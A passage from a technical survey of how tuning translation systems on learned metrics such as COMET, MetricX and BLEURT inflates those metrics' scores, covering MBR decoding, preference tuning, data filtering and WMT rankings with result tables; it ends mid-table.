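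The study does not use BLEURT but reports MetricX, a closely related metric from Google. After tuning on xCOMET with three sources, MetricX improved in all eight directions that involve Czech, German, Icelandic or Russian. BLEU rose in the four directions into English and fell in the four out of English. The two families of learned metrics thus agreed with each other and disagreed with the lexical metrics, as in the ALMA-R results.

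The fall in chrF depended on which candidate translations were used. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues removed the human references from the pool, chrF rose, but most of the CometKiwi gain disappeared. When they used only ALMA's own samples and adjusted the quality of the preferred and rejected translations, nearly all of the CometKiwi gain remained and chrF fell by only 0.38. They suggest that translations from a single model are similar in style, so tuning is less likely to change the model's wording wholesale.

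This may help explain why BLEU rose for LILT and fell for ALMA-R. DQO also takes every candidate from the model it is tuning. LILT and ALMA-R differ in other ways, including model size, loss function and initial model quality, so this explanation is only plausible. Still, a fall in a lexical metric may partly reflect how the developers built their preference pairs, not only a change in translation quality.

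When the reference was in the pool, chrF always scored it highest, and tuning on chrF made the model worse on every metric, including chrF. Without the reference, tuning on chrF produced the opposite conflict, with chrF rising to 51.11 while xCOMET and CometKiwi both fell below the untuned model. The learned metrics were the held-out checks here, but the study has no human ratings, a limitation the researchers acknowledge, so it is unknown whether translation quality actually fell.

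### Reinforcement learning on learned metrics

More recent translation models use reinforcement learning, which, like minimum risk training, makes translations with a high reward more probable. *RIVAL* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2016 that used BLEU as the reward. Many developers now use learned metrics instead. *R1-T1* (2025), for example, describes a model that reasons before it translates, and uses reference-based COMET to score the model's answers.

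Other developers combine several rewards so that no single metric's errors dominate. Tencent's *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) describes three: xCOMET, a score from the language model DeepSeek-V3, and a measure of how many key terms match the reference. The researchers added the term reward because xCOMET may overlook specialised vocabulary. The models still began to repeat themselves late in training, a milder form of the collapse that Yan and colleagues produced with BLEURT.

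Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an even broader mix of rewards. It includes MetricX-24 used without references, a 27-billion-parameter language model that marks errors as MQM raters do, and the model that training starts from, prompted to judge naturalness. The error-marking model was trained on WMT's MQM ratings from 2020 to 2023.

Combining rewards probably makes training more robust, but it leaves fewer metrics for an independent check. For a model tuned like TranslateGemma, COMET-22 would be a better check than BLEURT, which is closely related to MetricX. For Hunyuan-MT, BLEURT would be better, because COMET-22 is too close to xCOMET.

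Some researchers have replaced the held-out metric with general-purpose language models. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) trains a judge called CuRIL to grade translations of social media posts on a four-level scale, then uses those grades as the reward for tuning Qwen3-8B, an open language model. Two other language models, GLM-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, both rated the tuned model above the original and above a version trained by ordinary imitation, on two test sets of 1,002 and 2,858 posts and comments.

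The reward needs an outside check because it is far from reliable. One version of the CuRIL judge gave exactly the right grade to only 40 percent of the 1,444 translations in its validation set. GLM-5 and Gemini come from different companies and were not used in the tuning, so they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes as CuRIL. However, all three are language models and may overrate the same kind of fluent but inaccurate translation.

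## Google's 2024 comparison of metric scores and human ratings

At the end of 2023, Google researchers Naskar, Deutsch and Freitag wrote in *Quality Estimation using Minimum Bayes Risk* that MBR decoding with metrics like BLEURT was known to be effective, and they built a QE metric on the same technique. A year later, Deutsch and Freitag worked with Geza Kovacs on a study of a newer translation model, in which human ratings were much less favourable to MBR decoding.

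Kovacs and colleagues use the term "metric bias" for the inflated scores that a metric gives to translations selected with it. They test whether reporting a different metric avoids the problem, and conclude that learned metrics also overestimate the quality of translations selected with other learned metrics.

### The experiment

The researchers used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, to produce 128 candidate translations of each source segment. They then used each of many tuning metrics to select one candidate per segment, with MBR decoding for metrics that need a reference and reranking for QE metrics.

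Google researchers scored the selected translations in 14 language pairs with every metric, so each metric was the tuning metric for one set of translations and a held-out metric for the others. The baseline was greedy decoding with the same model. For six of the language pairs, raters also marked errors under MQM in 400 segments per pair.

### What the raters found

In the human ratings, translations selected by a single learned metric did not generally score better than those from greedy decoding, and in four cases they scored significantly worse. Other learned metrics still scored them higher than the greedy translations. A developer who relied on those metrics would have used much more computation to produce translations that people did not prefer.

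In one of the paper's examples, about a seller who has not yet shipped, the translation is fluent but wrong. MBR decoding can choose such a translation even when most of the candidates are right. Suppose a metric adds 0.03 to a candidate's score for fluent phrasing and deducts 0.02 for a mistake in meaning. A fluent but wrong candidate then gains 0.01 against every candidate used as a reference. Averaging over more references does not remove this advantage, because the same scoring error occurs in every comparison. A second metric that also gives too much weight to phrasing will score the wrong translation too highly as well.

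### Greedy decoding as a baseline

Selection can also fail even when no metric scores bad translations above good ones. The earlier model of private and shared errors compares the selected translation with a typical candidate, but greedy decoding is often a harder baseline to beat. A random sample sometimes includes an improbable word that spoils the sentence, and greedy decoding avoids such words. Selection must make up for this difference before it can improve on the greedy translation.

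Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the tuning metric and quality among the candidates for one sentence, and let $g$ be the greedy translation's lead over a typical candidate, measured in standard deviations of quality. Under the same normal model as before, selection improves on greedy decoding only if

$$k\rho > g$$

where $k$ is about 2.59 for 128 candidates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\rho$ is 0.2 and $g$ is 0.8. Selection gains 0.52 standard deviations over a typical candidate, so it ends up 0.28 below the greedy translation.

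Suppose that a held-out metric has a correlation of 0.6 with the tuning metric, and that the greedy translation scores 0.8 standard deviations above a typical candidate on this metric too. The selected translation then scores 1.55 standard deviations above a typical candidate and 0.75 above the greedy translation. The held-out score therefore rises even though quality has fallen.

Both metrics in this example correlate positively with quality. A misleading gain over greedy decoding can therefore arise simply because the metrics correlate with each other much more strongly than with human ratings. A misleading gain over a typical candidate also requires a shared error that favors worse translations. Metrics are more likely to correlate this way when the translation model is strong, because its candidates are mostly acceptable and differ in ways that metrics measure poorly.

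Google's result does not carry over directly to preference tuning. In LILT's preference pairs, the rejected translation was a random lower-scoring candidate, usually not the greedy translation. The model can learn something useful from such a pair if the preferred translation is better than the rejected one, even if the greedy translation is better than both. The human ratings in Japanese and Lithuanian are therefore compatible with Google's result.

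### How BLEURT scored the selected translations

BLEURT showed less favourable results than the other learned metrics. Greedy translations had an average BLEURT score of 77.3. Apart from BLEURT itself, the study used eight tuning metrics from the COMET and MetricX families. The BLEURT score fell with six of them and rose only with XCOMET-XL and COMET-22. It fell to 75.6 when translations were selected with MetricX-QE, the version of MetricX that needs no reference.

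The fall under MetricX-QE is 0.017 on the scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the BLEURT gain for LILT's tuned model. This is surprising because MetricX is more closely related to BLEURT than any other learned metric is. But BLEURT uses a reference and MetricX-QE doesn't, and that difference may have mattered more here than their common origins, as it seems to have when Google reranked translations with COMET-QE.

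On these averages, BLEURT often indicated a problem that xCOMET and CometKiwi did not, which is encouraging for its use as a held-out metric. However, the averages alone cannot show that BLEURT agreed with the raters, because they cover 14 language pairs and the human ratings cover only six. BLEURT could have fallen mainly in the other eight. For example, it would fall by 1.7 points on average if it rose by 0.5 in each rated pair and fell by 3.35 in each of the rest. Kovacs and colleagues have released their dataset with one file per language pair, which should make a closer comparison easier.

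A fall in BLEURT also does not prove that the selected translations were worse than the greedy ones. Greedy decoding produces predictable wording, which may be closer to the reference, and BLEURT scores may be too high for translations close to the reference. Raters generally did not prefer the selected translations, so this explanation is less likely here than in Google's earlier study, where lexical metrics fell but the translations improved. It remains possible in individual languages.

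The two exceptions matter because COMET-22 is a common tuning metric. Fernandes and colleagues also found that BLEURT scores rose when they selected translations with an earlier version of COMET, whether or not people preferred the results. BLEURT thus seems to be a stricter check on some COMET metrics than on others. The drop in BLEURT scores with most of the related metrics does not mean that developers can rely on it to detect over-optimisation of COMET-22.

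The study's broad conclusion still applies to a metric whose score falls. If raters find a larger drop in quality than the metric indicates, the metric has overestimated the selected translations, even though it correctly showed a decline. A developer can use such a metric to decide whether to keep the greedy baseline, but it is less useful for estimating how much the selection reduced quality.

### Selecting with several metrics

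Kovacs and colleagues' remedy is to select translations using several metrics together, called an ensemble. In their human evaluations, MBR decoding with an ensemble outperformed MBR decoding with a single metric. Single-metric MBR decoding did not generally outperform greedy decoding, so outperforming it is a weaker result than outperforming greedy decoding.

If developers average the raw scores of different metrics, the metric with the widest range can dominate. MetricX-24 scores, for example, span 25 points, while most COMET scores lie between 0 and 1. Developers can instead rank the candidates under each metric and choose the one with the best average rank. This gives each metric the same influence but discards how much better one candidate is than another.

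The table uses the earlier model of shared and private errors to show which errors an ensemble can correct. It gives the expected gains over a typical candidate when a developer chooses the best of 128. Quality, the shared error and each metric's private error all have a variance of 1, and the shared error is unrelated to quality. For simplicity, the ensemble averages the scores of four metrics on the same scale.

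| Selection by | Gain on a metric used for selection | Gain on a held-out metric | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One metric | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Four metrics | 3.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |

The ensemble chooses better translations, but averaging doesn't remove the shared error, so the gain on the held-out metric is still twice the real gain. The overstatement grows slightly in absolute terms, from 1.5 to 1.7, because private errors now affect the selection less, while quality and the shared error both affect it more.

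A better method of selecting translations does not necessarily make them easier to evaluate. An ensemble of closely related metrics may produce better translations than any one of them, but still raise another related metric's score far more than it raises quality. Adding a metric whose errors differ from the others' should help more than adding another version of COMET.

Kovacs and colleagues' human results support combining metrics more than Schmidt and colleagues' test did, in which averaging four metrics did not meaningfully improve agreement with human ratings on German news. Schmidt and colleagues averaged metric scores for existing translations, while Kovacs and colleagues searched 128 candidates for the highest-scoring ones. A search is likely to find unusual translations that one metric badly overrates, which gives the other metrics more errors to correct. Yan and colleagues saw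 an extreme case of this in training, where adding COMET prevented the collapse that BLEURT alone had caused.

### BLEURT inside an ensemble

BLEURT is not a held-out metric if it belongs to the ensemble, even if its weight is small. In the four-metric example, a member's score rises by 3.9, compared with 3.5 for a metric outside the ensemble. The extra 0.4 comes from the member's private error. Candidates that BLEURT overrates are more likely to be chosen, and BLEURT then scores them highly in evaluation.

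Including BLEURT in the ensemble may still improve the translations, especially if the other members are all COMET metrics. But a large ensemble may leave only lexical metrics and metrics closely related to its members to hold out.

BLEURT is not fully independent of an ensemble that contains MetricX and COMET, even when BLEURT is not part of it. Some researchers therefore try to correct the scores after selection, but human ratings provide a check that does not depend on how the metrics are related.

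### Why earlier studies found gains

These results conflict with Google's 2021 experiment, in which human raters preferred translations selected with BLEURT. One obvious difference is the translation model. The earlier model's beam search output contained many errors, and using a metric to select among candidates can improve such output by avoiding clear mistakes. If Gemini's greedy translations already avoid most of them, the selection depends on finer differences, where the metric's own errors have more influence.

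The condition $k\rho > g$ may also explain why the smaller model failed in the 2021 experiment. Its random samples were probably much worse than its beam search translations, so selection had a large lead to overcome. With Gemini, both the lead and the metric's correlation with quality among the candidates may be smaller. On this account, MBR decoding works best with a model that often produces good candidates but still makes mistakes that the metric can detect. Neither study measured the lead or the correlation directly, so this is only a possible explanation.

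Kovacs and colleagues used only one translation model, which limits how far the result generalises. Another model might produce a different range of candidates or a weaker greedy translation. Even a different sampling method could change the result, because it would change both the quality of a typical candidate and the number of unusual candidates that a metric might overrate.

Only one rater judged each item, so the human scores also contain the kind of error that Schmidt and colleagues reduced by averaging pairs of annotators. Averaging over 400 segments per language pair cancels some of this error. The study found no general improvement over greedy decoding, but selection could have had a small benefit that went undetected. The four significant losses are harder to attribute to noisy ratings, although some significant results can be expected by chance when a study makes many comparisons.

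## Metric interference in data filtering, decoding and the WMT24 ranking

Kovacs and colleagues compared selected translations with greedy translations from the same model. Developers also use metrics to compare their systems with competitors', and that comparison can be misleading when only one developer has tuned on a metric. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference (MINT), which means using the same or related metrics for both tuning and evaluation. The researchers work at Unbabel and IST, where COMET comes from, and their main example is a translation system they helped build.

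### Direct and indirect interference

A metric $\mathcal{M}$ normally scores a system's translation $h(x)$ of a source $x$ against a reference $r$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x), r)$$

Under interference, the translation itself depends on a metric $\mathcal{M}'$:

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}(x, h(x; \mathcal{M}'), r)$$

Here $\mathcal{M}'$ may be the same metric as $\mathcal{M}$ or one that is spuriously correlated with it, meaning that the two correlate more than their agreement with human judgement explains. In the earlier model, this is the shared error $s$. By this definition, checking a COMET-tuned system with BLEURT is also interference if the two metrics share errors.

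Interference is direct when a system uses the metric to choose among finished translations, as in MBR decoding. It is indirect when the metric affects the model's weights $\theta$ through data filtering or preference tuning, so that the translation becomes $h(x; \theta(\mathcal{M}))$. Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to distort scores more. They test data filtering and MBR decoding but leave preference tuning to later work, so their results apply only loosely to LILT's model and ALMA-R.

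### Filtering training data

For the filtering experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on four selections of 80,000 translation examples from a pool of 10 million. One selection was random. The other three contained the examples that scored highest on CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX-23 respectively, with each metric used without reference translations.

The metrics selected very different examples. The largest reported overlap, between CometKiwi and MetricX, comes to only about 4,800 examples. The overlap between xCOMET and MetricX comes to about 30, far fewer than the roughly 640 that two random selections of this size would share.

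The table shows the resulting models' English–Chinese scores on the WMT 2023 test set. All scores except MetricX's have a maximum of 100. MetricX counts errors, so lower is better.

| Training data chosen by | chrF | COMET-22 | BLEURT-20 | CometKiwi | xCOMET (no reference) | MetricX (no reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 24.36 | 76.78 | 59.71 | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 |
| CometKiwi | 26.57 | 79.28 | 62.73 | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 |
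| xCOMET | 26.13 | 77.51 | 59.05 | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 |
| MetricX | 24.04 | 78.74 | 61.87 | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 |

Filtering improved scores on most metrics, including the lexical ones. Each filtering metric also gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected, which is what interference would produce.

That second pattern is weaker in the other three language pairs, English–German, German–English and Chinese–English. There, the model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored best on both xCOMET and the reference-free MetricX. Filtering did not always help. For German–English, training on MetricX's selection gave worse scores than training on random data on every metric, including MetricX itself, except BLEU.

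xCOMET's English–German selection is a warning about BLEURT. Compared with random data, it raised xCOMET from 61.23 to 63.00 and BLEURT from 53.61 to 53.97. But chrF fell from 50.75 to 39.61, COMET fell from 69.34 to 65.46, and the reference-free MetricX score worsened from 6.65 to 10.06. Nobody rated the translations, but losses that large suggest that the model got worse while BLEURT rose slightly.

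The held-out metrics point fairly clearly to CometKiwi as the best filter in this experiment, although Pombal and colleagues say that interference makes this hard to determine. The model trained on CometKiwi's selection scored highest on BLEU, chrF and BLEURT in all four language pairs. BLEURT is more closely related to MetricX than to CometKiwi, so bias towards a related metric would more likely have favoured MetricX's selection.

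### Decoding with COMET and BLEURT

The MBR experiment used Tower-v2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter translation model from Unbabel and its partners. The researchers sampled 20 candidates per segment and selected one with COMET-22, BLEURT-20, chrF or BLEU. The two learned metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT-20, gave conflicting results for English–Chinese.

| Decoding | BLEU | COMET-22 | BLEURT-20 | CometKiwi | MetricX (with reference) |
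|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.46 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Selecting with either COMET or BLEURT lowered the other metric's scores but raised CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX scores. A developer who tuned on COMET would therefore have seen a warning in the BLEURT scores but not in the other three. Selecting with BLEU or chrF rarely improved any score.

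The disagreement between COMET and BLEURT is small and easily disappears. The next table shows the changes in score relative to greedy decoding for the other language pairs, and for English–Chinese with 50 candidates or the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower.

| Setting | BLEURT, selecting with COMET | BLEURT, selecting with BLEURT | COMET, selecting with BLEURT | COMET, selecting with COMET |
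|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | −0.34 | +1.44 | −0.16 | +1.16 |
| English–Chinese, 50 candidates | −0.01 | +2.04 | +0.06 | +1.50 |
| English–Chinese, 70B model | +0.01 | +1.69 | −0.11 | +1.21 |
| English–German | +0.99 | +2.39 | +0.30 | +1.31 |
| German–English | +0.25 | +0.92 | +0.32 | +0.74 |
| Chinese–English | +0.15 | +0.97 | +0.13 | +0.74 |

The effect of a larger pool fits the earlier explanation of greedy decoding. Selection by COMET from 20 candidates may not make up for the greedy translation's higher BLEURT score, while selection from 50 nearly does. If so, the small fall in BLEURT does not by itself show that selection by COMET produced bad translations.

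In every row, each metric gained less than half as much when held out as when used for selection. Fernandes and colleagues found the same with older models. But without human ratings, the experiment cannot show how much of BLEURT's smaller gain reflects better translation.

The researchers also tried two language models trained as judges, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, on Chinese–English. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 and improved InstructScore's slightly, from −6.07 to −5.99, but COMET fell from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore also improved both judges' scores and lowered COMET and chrF. A second language-model judge may therefore be a weak check on the first.

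### What happens to single segments

To see where the disagreements come from, Pombal and colleagues compared changes in COMET and chrF for each segment of the English–Chinese test set. They first replaced the 7B model with the 70B model, using greedy decoding for both, so that the improvement involved no metric. COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70 percent of segments.

They then compared the 7B model's greedy output with the output COMET selected. The two metrics still moved together in about 63 percent of segments, but in about a third COMET rose while chrF fell, so the fall in average chrF comes from a minority of segments. Where chrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gain of that size would match human preference about 95 percent of the time, but the researchers warn against applying that figure after selection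 by COMET.

Selecting with BLEURT distorted COMET scores in a similar way, though less strongly, leaving them higher than the chrF scores would predict. Average COMET fell only from 87.22 to 87.06, while chrF fell by more than 4 points. In an ordinary comparison, a chrF drop that large would come with a larger drop in COMET.

The researchers attribute this to the correlation between COMET and BLEURT, which averages 0.75 for translations of the same source, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This is the highest correlation between any two learned metrics in the study, including pairs from the same developers.

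| Metric | Correlation with COMET-22 | Correlation with BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.752 | – |
| MetricX, with reference | 0.692 | 0.678 |
| chrF | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| xCOMET, with reference | 0.623 | 0.586 |
| CometKiwi | 0.560 | 0.471 |
| MetricX, without reference | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| xCOMET, without reference | 0.409 | 0.359 |

Whether two metrics use the reference seems to affect their correlation more than who made them. Unbabel's COMET-22 correlates more strongly with Google's BLEURT, which also uses the reference, than with Unbabel's CometKiwi, which doesn't. BLEURT correlates much less with CometKiwi than with COMET, which suggests that it was a more independent check on LILT's CometKiwi-tuned model than it would be on a COMET-tuned one. But a high correlation may reflect translation quality as well as shared errors, and a low correlation may only mean that one of the metrics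 is noisy.

The comparison with chrF has a similar weakness. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that lexical metrics may be biased against the selected translations, and leave it to later work to measure how much of the gap is due to this bias.

They therefore repeated the analysis with human ratings from WMT 2024, again for English–Chinese. GPT-4, which the raters placed first in that language pair, was the system without interference, and a version of Tower that selects translations with COMET was the system with it. They compared each with four systems that had not used COMET. Large COMET gains came with smaller gains in human ratings for Tower than for GPT-4. This is better evidence of distortion than the chrF comparison, though GPT-4 and Tower differ in far more than their decoding. The analysis also covers only COMET, the metric used for selection. The study did not test BLEURT scores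 against human ratings in this way, so its warning that a correlated metric may be just as misleading as the tuning metric is plausible but unproven for BLEURT.

### Tower at WMT24

WMT's main translation task gives all participants the same test set and ranks their systems by human ratings. Because those ratings take months, the organisers first released a ranking based on metrics. In *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) describe the human ranking as superior and say it will supersede the metric-based one.

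Unbabel and IST entered a 70-billion-parameter version of Tower in WMT24. *TOWER-V2* (Rei, Pombal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system selects translations from 100 candidates. One method is MBR decoding with COMET-22, and another is tuned reranking with QE metrics including CometKiwi and xCOMET. The final system keeps the MBR translation unless all the QE metrics score the reranked one higher.

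The developers knew that this would inflate scores on those metrics. They kept the MetricX family out of tuning and used it as their main held-out evaluation metric. For translation out of English, the average error score from a large reference-free MetricX was 1.40 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.32 for Tower with greedy decoding and 0.89 for the final Tower system. Selection accounted for 0.43 of Tower's 0.51-point lead over Claude. Tower came first on MetricX in all 11 language pairs.

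In a small human evaluation, in-house linguists also rated MBR decoding above greedy decoding. On a scale up to 100, ratings rose from 85.43 to 88.50 for German and from 84.11 to 85.47 for Chinese. The MetricX gain therefore matched the direction of change in human ratings for those languages, although Google's raters found no general benefit from selecting with a single metric.

Against other developers' systems, Tower ranked first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, AutoRank, but Pombal and colleagues report that it did not do so with human raters. AutoRank averaged two metrics, MetricX-XL and CometKiwi-XL, after scaling each so that the best system got 1 and the worst got the number of systems. Tower's developers had held out the MetricX family and had used CometKiwi-XL in reranking.

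### Whether another metric would have ranked Tower better

Pombal and colleagues used the WMT24 human ratings to test how accurately each metric placed Tower among its competitors. Their measure, soft pairwise accuracy, also takes confidence into account. For each pair of systems $i$ and $j$, a significance test on the human ratings gives a p-value $p^h_{ij}$ and the same test on the metric's scores gives $p^m_{ij}$. Accuracy is the average over all pairs of

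$$1 - |p^h_{ij} - p^m_{ij}|$$

A metric scores close to 1 on a pair of systems if it favors the same system as the raters with similar confidence, close to 0 if the metric and the raters favor opposite systems with high confidence, and 0.5 if the metric favors one system with high confidence but the raters are evenly split. The researchers counted only pairs that include Tower. The last column covers Tower's comparisons with three strong commercial models, GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

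| Metric | All systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (used for selection) | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX-XL | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |

No other metric did better than COMET, even though COMET had chosen most of Tower's translations, so a developer who followed the usual advice to switch metrics would have gained nothing.

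The test is a slightly unfair assessment of held-out metrics, because Tower's developers had also used CometKiwi and xCOMET in reranking. MetricX is the only learned metric in the table that was not used to select translations. The researchers did not test BLEURT on its own, so it might have done better or worse than MetricX.

The results by language pair show why the learned metrics scored so similarly. These are the accuracies among strong systems for seven of the 11 pairs.

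| Language pair | COMET-22 | CometKiwi | MetricX-XL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| English–Russian | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| English–Chinese | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| English–Icelandic | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| English–Japanese | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.79 |

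In most language pairs, the learned metrics have the same accuracy to four decimal places. This is hard to explain unless they all ranked Tower above the commercial models with near certainty, in which case one of them cannot be used to check another. Their accuracy would then depend only on the raters' preferences. The figures imply that raters also put Tower clearly ahead in Czech and Russian, but mostly favoured the commercial models in Japanese and Japanese–Chinese.

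chrF's figures are close to a mirror image, as if it had confidently placed Tower below all three rivals. It was more accurate than the learned metrics in Icelandic, Japanese, Czech–Ukrainian and Japanese–Chinese, and much less accurate in the other seven pairs. Selection by a learned metric tends to lower chrF whether or not the translations improve, so this does not make chrF a reliable judge.

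COMET's average advantage among strong systems also comes almost entirely from Czech–Ukrainian, where it seems to have got one more of the three comparisons right than CometKiwi did. It is safer to conclude that switching metrics made no difference than that the tuning metric was better.

### How MintAdjust works

Pombal and colleagues propose MintAdjust, a method that corrects the tuning metric's scores without human ratings. It estimates the COMET score a translation would have received if COMET had not been used to choose it.

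1. The researchers take translations from a system that no metric influenced at decoding, in this case Tower with greedy decoding.
2. They score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics, chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. They train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. They score every competing system's translations with the four metrics and use the forest's predictions in place of the real COMET scores.

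In the earlier model of private and shared errors, this removes COMET's private error. If only COMET overrates a translation, the forest predicts a lower score. Errors that COMET shares with the other metrics remain, because the forest's input scores already contain them. The researchers recognise this and hope that using many metrics will dilute the biases of each. MintAdjust is in effect a weighted combination of other metrics, with weights fitted to match COMET instead of human raters.

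MintAdjust improved only slightly on COMET. Over all system pairs, their accuracies were almost identical, at 0.8278 for MintAdjust and 0.8277 for COMET. MintAdjust was more accurate in seven language pairs, but a drop from 0.81 to 0.72 in English–Ukrainian cancelled most of the gain. Among strong systems, its accuracy was 0.6846, compared with 0.6775 for COMET, and it was at least as accurate as COMET in every language pair. The largest improvement among these systems was in Japanese–Chinese, where accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.27, though MintAdjust still ranked most of the system pairs incorrectly.

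A version of AutoRank built from the same four metrics had an accuracy of 0.8199 over all pairs and 0.6476 among strong systems. Scaling and averaging the metrics by segment instead of by system raised accuracy among strong systems to 0.6757. Keeping segment scores can therefore provide most of MintAdjust's advantage over AutoRank without predicting COMET.

For single segments, the researchers counted how often each method scored the translation that raters preferred higher. Among strong systems, MintAdjust was right in 45.5 percent of cases, xCOMET in 45.1 percent and COMET in 44.6 percent. (The figures are below half partly because the test counts a tie between raters as correct only if the metric also gives an exact tie.)

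The choice of metrics made more difference than the correction method. With only reference-based metrics as inputs, which include BLEURT, MintAdjust's accuracy over all pairs rose to 0.8512. Also training it on the output of all the other systems instead of Tower's raised this to 0.8656. With only QE metrics, accuracy stayed at 0.8199, and with only lexical metrics it was 0.6505 at best. QE metrics had helped to select Tower's translations, so leaving them out may have removed some of the interference. But 0.8656 is the best of 18 versions, all scored on the same human ratings, so a developer would need to confirm it on another test set before relying on it.

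### WMT after 2024

The organisers changed AutoRank the following year. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined five scores with equal weight. Three came from learned metrics, CometKiwi-XL, xCOMET-XL and a hybrid MetricX-24. The other two came from language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, which judged the translations without references. The organisers also changed the scaling so that a few very poor systems would not squeeze the rest together. A system's score $x$ on each metric becomes

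$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{Q_{100} - Q_{25}}$$

where $Q_{100}$ is the best system's score and $Q_{25}$ is the score that a quarter of the systems fall below.

The organisers did not expect this to solve the problem. They warned that the ranking may favour systems that use reranking or MBR decoding, that learned metrics correlate strongly with one another, and that some participants used the same judging prompt as a reward for their own systems.

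Metrics and human raters disagreed again at WMT25. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system from Tencent, came first in the automatic ranking in all but one language pair. Human raters placed it well below the top systems, though it did well among smaller open models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, winning in 14 language pairs. The preliminary scores for two language pairs show how the automatic ranking arose. Higher is better in every column.

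| Translation from English | System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 |
| Czech | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.388 | −5.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |
| Egyptian Arabic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 0.267 | −7.6 | 79.5 | 84.5 |

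All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher than Gemini, while both language models used as judges scored Gemini higher, though only barely for Command A in Czech. The three learned metrics outweighed the two judges in the average. Tencent's technical report on its Hunyuan translation models lists xCOMET among the training rewards, which may explain part of the pattern. If so, the advantage also carried over to MetricX, which the report does not list as a reward.

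The exception to Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead was apparently Bhojpuri, one of two languages that the organisers ranked by chrF++ alone because they did not trust the other metrics for them. Shy-hunyuan-MT scored 28.8 and Gemini 40.6. Shy-hunyuan-MT may just be weak in Bhojpuri, which has little training data, so this is not clear evidence of interference in other languages.

Errors in AutoRank can also affect the human evaluation. In 2025 the organisers could not afford human ratings for every system, so they used AutoRank to choose about 18 per language pair. A system tuned on a metric could therefore take the place of a better one that wasn't. AutoRank was the official result for the systems left out.

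WMT (2026) announced that it would release no preliminary automatic ranking that year and that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones. The human evaluation was to be contrastive, with raters comparing systems' translations. The organisers appear to have followed this plan, since *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the task's findings under the title "Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale". Without an official automatic ranking, developers can no longer improve their position in one by tuning on its metrics.

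WMT also planned to provide no human references for many of the 2026 language pairs, and it encouraged translators to produce the remaining references by editing machine output. BLEURT needs a reference, so it cannot be used for the pairs without one. Where the reference is edited machine output, BLEURT may favour the system that produced that output.

Developers have begun to use language models both to select translations and to evaluate them. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models compare candidate translations in pairs and vote for the best. Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) cites work by Lavie and colleagues showing that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human ratings, and reports the same result from internal tests. Cohere therefore uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score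 accuracy and fluency on the WMT26 test set without reference translations.

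## Several held-out metrics combined with human ratings

Switching from one learned metric to another did not change Tower's ranking at WMT24. Some researchers therefore report several metrics and collect human ratings for a sample of the output. With the right statistical methods, even a small sample of ratings can correct a biased metric.

### Reranking with up to 1,024 candidates

Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, studied how far reranking can improve translations as the number of candidates grows. They used five sizes of Qwen2.5, an open language model with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and sampled 1,024 translations of each segment in seven WMT24 language pairs. They used CometKiwi only to select translations. They evaluated the selected translations with BLEU, chrF++, MetricX, xCOMET and ReMedy (a newer learned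 metric), all of which had access to the reference. The table gives English–Chinese scores for three of the models. Higher is better in every column.

| Model | Candidates | BLEU | chrF++ | ReMedy | MetricX | xCOMET |
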